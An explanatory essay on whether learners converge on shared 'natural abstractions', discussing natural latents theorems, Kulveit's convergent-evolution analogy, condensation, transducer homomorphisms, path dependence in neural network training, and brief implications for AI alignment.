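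Wentworth considers the first two claims empirical. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence, but wrote in 2021 that he wasn't yet sure what they should say. The argument for convergence runs roughly as follows:

1. The world contains short summaries that are useful for prediction.
2. Capable learners are under pressure to find them.
3. Learners find them whatever route their learning takes.
4. So capable learners share abstractions.

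The summaries exist regardless of path dependence, since a gear's angle is useful to know whatever anyone learned first. Path dependence does bear on the claim that learners find the summaries by any route. That claim is false if taken literally, because a network that stops training after its first lesson will miss most of them. A more reasonable version covers only routes that provide enough evidence and leave the learner able to use it. Much of the disagreement is about how often real learners' routes meet those conditions.

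### What two good models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one model's concepts must be present in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the connection between them with a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers instead of observing directly. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

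- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, seeing X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X2 alone.

Temperature is their standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant one.

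A simpler example is a factory that paints all the toys in a crate the same colour, either red or blue, and stamps each toy with its own random number. X1 and X2 are two toys from the same crate. The crate's colour is a natural latent, because you can tell it from either toy and the toys have nothing else in common.

Suppose Alice's latent is the colour. Bob may use a different latent that also mediates between the toys, but it must determine the colour. Otherwise, seeing the first toy would reveal the colour of the second, so the latent would not account for everything the toys share. Bob might use the colour plus the first toy's number, for instance, which includes Alice's concept.

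Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could always use either toy as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each.

#### When the conditions hold only roughly

The theorem tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, then:

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ 2 × uncertainty about Alice's latent, given one observable

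Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Suppose the factory paints each toy the wrong colour one time in ten, and Alice's latent is the intended colour. After seeing one toy, she still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that colour. The limit is therefore 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, because the colour had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

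If X1 and X2 are instead two groups of nine toys, either group leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty, and the limit falls to about 0.01. Wentworth and Lorell do the same with a biased die, comparing two groups of 500 rolls instead of 1,000 single rolls. So a concept can be natural for large samples of the world but not for small ones.

A looser definition requires only that each observable alone contain as much information about the latent as both observables together. Such latents are easier to test for in data but give weaker guarantees. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind also exists, at least approximately. The online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof. A new proof followed in August 2026, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural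 Latent)*.

#### From one concept to many

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to the many concepts people use at once, at different levels of generality. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates the theory with 36 points that form four clusters, which form two groups. One model could predict each point from all the previous ones. Another could have a variable for each group, each cluster and the clusters' common shape. Condensation favours the second model because that model stores each piece of information with exactly the points it affects.

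If two models are both perfectly organised in this sense, anyone who knows a concept in one model and the more general concepts above it can work out the corresponding concept in the other. This requires that a single observation be enough to identify every concept that applies to it, which is rarely exactly true. The theory has a weaker result for models that come close.

#### What the theorems leave open

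A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if the observables share some information that each reveals with certainty, and are independent given that information. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables and make the same predictions about them.

Order affects learning before those assumptions hold. Adults in the egg puzzle saw the same six trials and ended up making different predictions, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also does not show which latents a learner with limited time, memory and data will form. Wentworth and Lorell write that convergence between minds was not their main focus, but they offer an intuition for it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the observables, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel will often tend to represent it. This supports the claim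 that learners are under pressure to find natural latents, but it does not show that they succeed from every starting point.

### Convergence as in evolution

Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, accepts that learners often converge but doubts that this reveals much about the world itself. He draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, though their ancestors were very different. But that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same sea and are shaped very differently.

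Kulveit thinks some pressures on learners are nearly universal, especially the pressure to compress. Describing an apple's atoms exactly would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as the apple's position and momentum, are enough for many purposes. He would expect aliens to discover arithmetic and the concept of solid objects, but to share concepts like money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

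His main evidence that convergence can be fragile comes from image recognition. A standard network and a person may both label a photograph an apple, but a change that people barely notice can make the network label it a toaster. Fort and co-workers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. Making these networks misclassify an image took changes that people could understand, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. The new design and training had apparently made the networks' concepts more like human ones.

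This example concerns the network's design, not the order in which it learns. Kulveit also suggests that higher-level abstractions depend on lower-level ones, much as a shark's shape depends on its backbone. Order would then matter directly, since a learner without the right early concepts might never reach the later ones. He doesn't develop the idea, but the egg puzzle fits it, since finding the multiplication first helped people reach the full rule. However, unlike evolution, which can't easily go back and give a squid a backbone, a learner can often acquire a missing concept later.

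*An ontology of representations* (2026) makes a related objection to the evidence from AI systems. It argues that these systems are converging on the world as human instruments and theories record it, which may not match the world's own structure.

#### Replies to Kulveit

One commenter on Kulveit's post asked how abstractions that belong to the world differ from abstractions that learners under similar pressures all adopt. The commenter thinks learners need to share only two pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. If so, nearly every capable learner would converge on the same abstractions, and Kulveit's hypothesis would be hard to tell apart from Wentworth's. The commenter concedes that if learners have to share more than that, the natural abstraction hypothesis loses the strength that makes it interesting.

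Another commenter argued that convergence depends on the environment. Systems that learn chess may share many representations, but an open-ended game like *Age of Empires* allows many ways to build a picture of the world, so what a system learns there should depend more on the path it takes. The commenter offered no experiment, but the suggestion is testable.

A third exchange concerned whether concepts depend on the choice of coordinates. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their red, green and blue components may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness. So if concepts are clusters, two learners might agree merely because they use similar coordinates. A defender of natural abstractions answered that the theory relies on information rather than distance. A smooth, reversible distortion can hide the clusters formed by points from two sources without losing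 any information about which source each point came from. This answers the objection to the definition of a natural abstraction, but a real learner may still find a concept much more easily in some coordinates than in others.

### Learners with different needs

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) is more sceptical. It attributes shared abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the learners, such as their senses, surroundings, limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory can do without many abstractions.

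The essay's best example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player gets points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other gets points for a white border around a black central square. Both see the same grid and have too little memory to list every case. The first player will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre".

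A commenter pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. So in a richer world, even a learner with unusual goals may need concepts that don't directly serve those goals.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that the world has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker learners use different parts of this set, depending on their senses and goals, while a highly capable and general learner needs nearly all of it. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. A system could in principle manage without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data.

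In replies to comments on his 2021 post, Wentworth also allows that learners may use different abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that two people who do have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it, because no other natural abstractions are arbitrarily close to it. He argues that people could not otherwise learn a word from a few examples.

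This makes the hypothesis more plausible but weakens its predictions about any two learners. One commenter on the 2021 post distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one, and thought competing schools in science count against uniqueness. If several sets of concepts are useful, order could influence which one a learner acquires first. Learners would then differ, though perhaps only temporarily.

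### Several properties under one name

Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, group eight properties under path dependence:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | How much do models with different random seeds differ? |
| Sensitivity to the setup | How much do small changes in the training method matter? |
| Distinct clusters | Do models fall into a few types, or vary continuously? |
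| Stability of clusters | Does a model return to its type after a small push? |
| Predictive power midway | Does a half-trained model show how the final one will turn out? |
| Sensitivity to early intervention | Can an early change alter the final model? |
| Survival of circuits | Do the parts that form early last until the end? |
| Closed-form bias | Can someone predict which solution training will favour without tracing the order of learning? |

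Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together but say they have no proof. They single out consistency over time, where a half-trained model resembles the finished one, and consistency between runs, where finished models resemble each other. If path dependence were a single scale, high path dependence would mean more consistency over time and less between runs. They doubt that the two are opposed in this way but leave the question open.

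LeDoux's arithmetic networks suggest that agreement between seeds can coexist with strong dependence on order. The networks' main frequency was predictable both from early in training and from runs with other seeds, but it changed with the order of the examples.

A disagreement in the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post concerned the same point. One commenter described a small network that ended with a different boundary between two classes if its first 100 or so training steps included a penalty on large weights. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. The commenter argued that nearly all random starts may lead to one result while a simple, deliberate intervention leads to another. The other side agreed that this can happen but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path would hardly matter under normal training.

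If every ordinary route leads to the same concepts, models trained in ordinary ways will probably share them. But the natural abstraction hypothesis covers a wide variety of learners, including some that take unusual routes.

### Does history fade with enough evidence?

Defenders of convergence can reply that the effects of order disappear in the long run. This is typically true of an ideal Bayesian learner, but not of gradient descent, which stops changing a network once no error remains.

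Natural latents strengthen the reply. The information in a natural latent is repeated across many separate parts of the world, so a learner that lacks the concept will keep meeting evidence that the concept would help explain. Suppose early lessons leave a learner without the concept of a crate's colour. If its predictions are worse than they could be, it still has error to learn from. If it predicts perfectly and its latent accounts for everything the toys share, the theorem implies that this latent already determines the colour.

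The reply fails when error remains but the learner can no longer reduce it, for example because a network has lost plasticity or a person has stopped looking for a better rule. The reply also gives little reason to expect convergence on concepts that are not natural latents. One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post expected "tree" to depend mostly on trees, but "justice" to depend partly on human social instincts and their long, chaotic evolutionary history. Evidence about people might lead a learner without that history to the human concept of justice, but more evidence about the rest of the world would not.

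### Are the differences only geometric?

Networks can differ without learning different concepts. Two networks may represent a feature with different strengths, or add angles at different frequencies, and still compute the same thing. An effect of order on a similarity score is therefore weak evidence against shared abstractions.

This reply doesn't apply to differences in what learners do, such as the different predictions people made in the egg puzzle. Kulveit's apple and toaster also show why matching answers on ordinary examples may not be enough to establish that a difference is only geometric. Two networks could agree on every normal photograph and still apply their concepts differently to unusual images. A researcher would also have to test unusual inputs or find out how the networks compute their answers.

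### Can learners still translate?

Two learners who organise their knowledge differently may still be able to work out each other's concepts. The theorem about natural latents partly supports this. If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it, but Alice's may not determine Bob's, because Bob's may contain extra information. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The translation that the theorem guarantees may also be hard to find. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but recovering them can take an enormous amount of computation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to discover which words refer to which natural latents.

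In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks when models that behave almost alike must have similar structures. A transducer is a model with hidden states that responds to each action with an observation. For example, one transducer alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while it receives the action "continue" and pauses when it receives "stay". Two states are enough for this, but a four-state version can do the same thing less efficiently. Merging pairs of its states turns it into the two-state version.

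Such a common core does not always exist. Cifuentes shows that even some simple behaviours have implementations that no approximate mapping of this kind connects. A positive result holds for linear transducers, whose states are vectors that change by linear maps. If the smallest possible versions of two linear transducers behave almost alike, both map approximately onto the same model, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. Under a mild extra condition, a similar result holds for transducers whose last state, action and observation determine the next state.

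Cifuentes sees this as theoretical support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, provided that networks contain structures of these kinds. But the linear result concerns the smallest possible models, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network's internal model will be that small. Early learning could leave a network with a larger model that behaves just as well.

Human experience suggests that translation may take a lot of work. One commenter on the 2021 post described traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by tracking a third, which may be imaginary, against the stars. Some anthropologists assumed this island was a refuge for emergencies, while the navigators had trouble with Western maps. People with similar brains, sailing the same seas, had acquired concepts that outsiders found very hard to understand.

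### Does greater capability widen the search?

More capable learners might search more thoroughly and so escape early concepts that weaker learners get stuck on. This is probably the best reply to the egg puzzle, where people's difficulty seems to come partly from limited search. Larger language models also kept their plasticity for longer, though all of them eventually lost some of it.

But a wider search helps only if something prompts the learner to use it, and a network with no error left has no such prompt, however large it is. Size also doesn't guarantee that later training can undo what earlier training built.

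The hypothesis could also become true by definition. If "capable" means able to use nearly all the natural abstractions, all capable learners will share them, and order can affect only whether a learner becomes capable. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure capability independently, for instance by success at a broad range of tasks. They could then compare the concepts of equally capable learners trained in different orders and check whether the differences shrink as capability grows.

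### Implications for AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Wentworth points out that people care about things like trees and other people, not about the positions of particles. If capable AI systems form the same concepts as people, specifying what people care about in terms the systems also use should be much easier.

Kulveit worries that an AI model's concept of goodness might agree with the human one in ordinary cases but diverge when the model optimises hard for it, as the image classifier's concept of "apple" did. He does not know whether this would happen. The commenter who defended nearly universal pressures guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, though the concept might help a system predict what people do. So the hypothesis could hold for concepts like "tree" but fail for some of the most important ones.

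Hebbar and Hubinger see advantages in strong path dependence. If a model's early structure lasts, developers can examine the model halfway through training, while it is simpler, and correct its course. Such checks are less useful if later training erases that structure. Weaker path dependence, however, would make results more consistent between companies that train models in slightly different ways. Commenters on their post added that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers may be able to choose how much of it they want.
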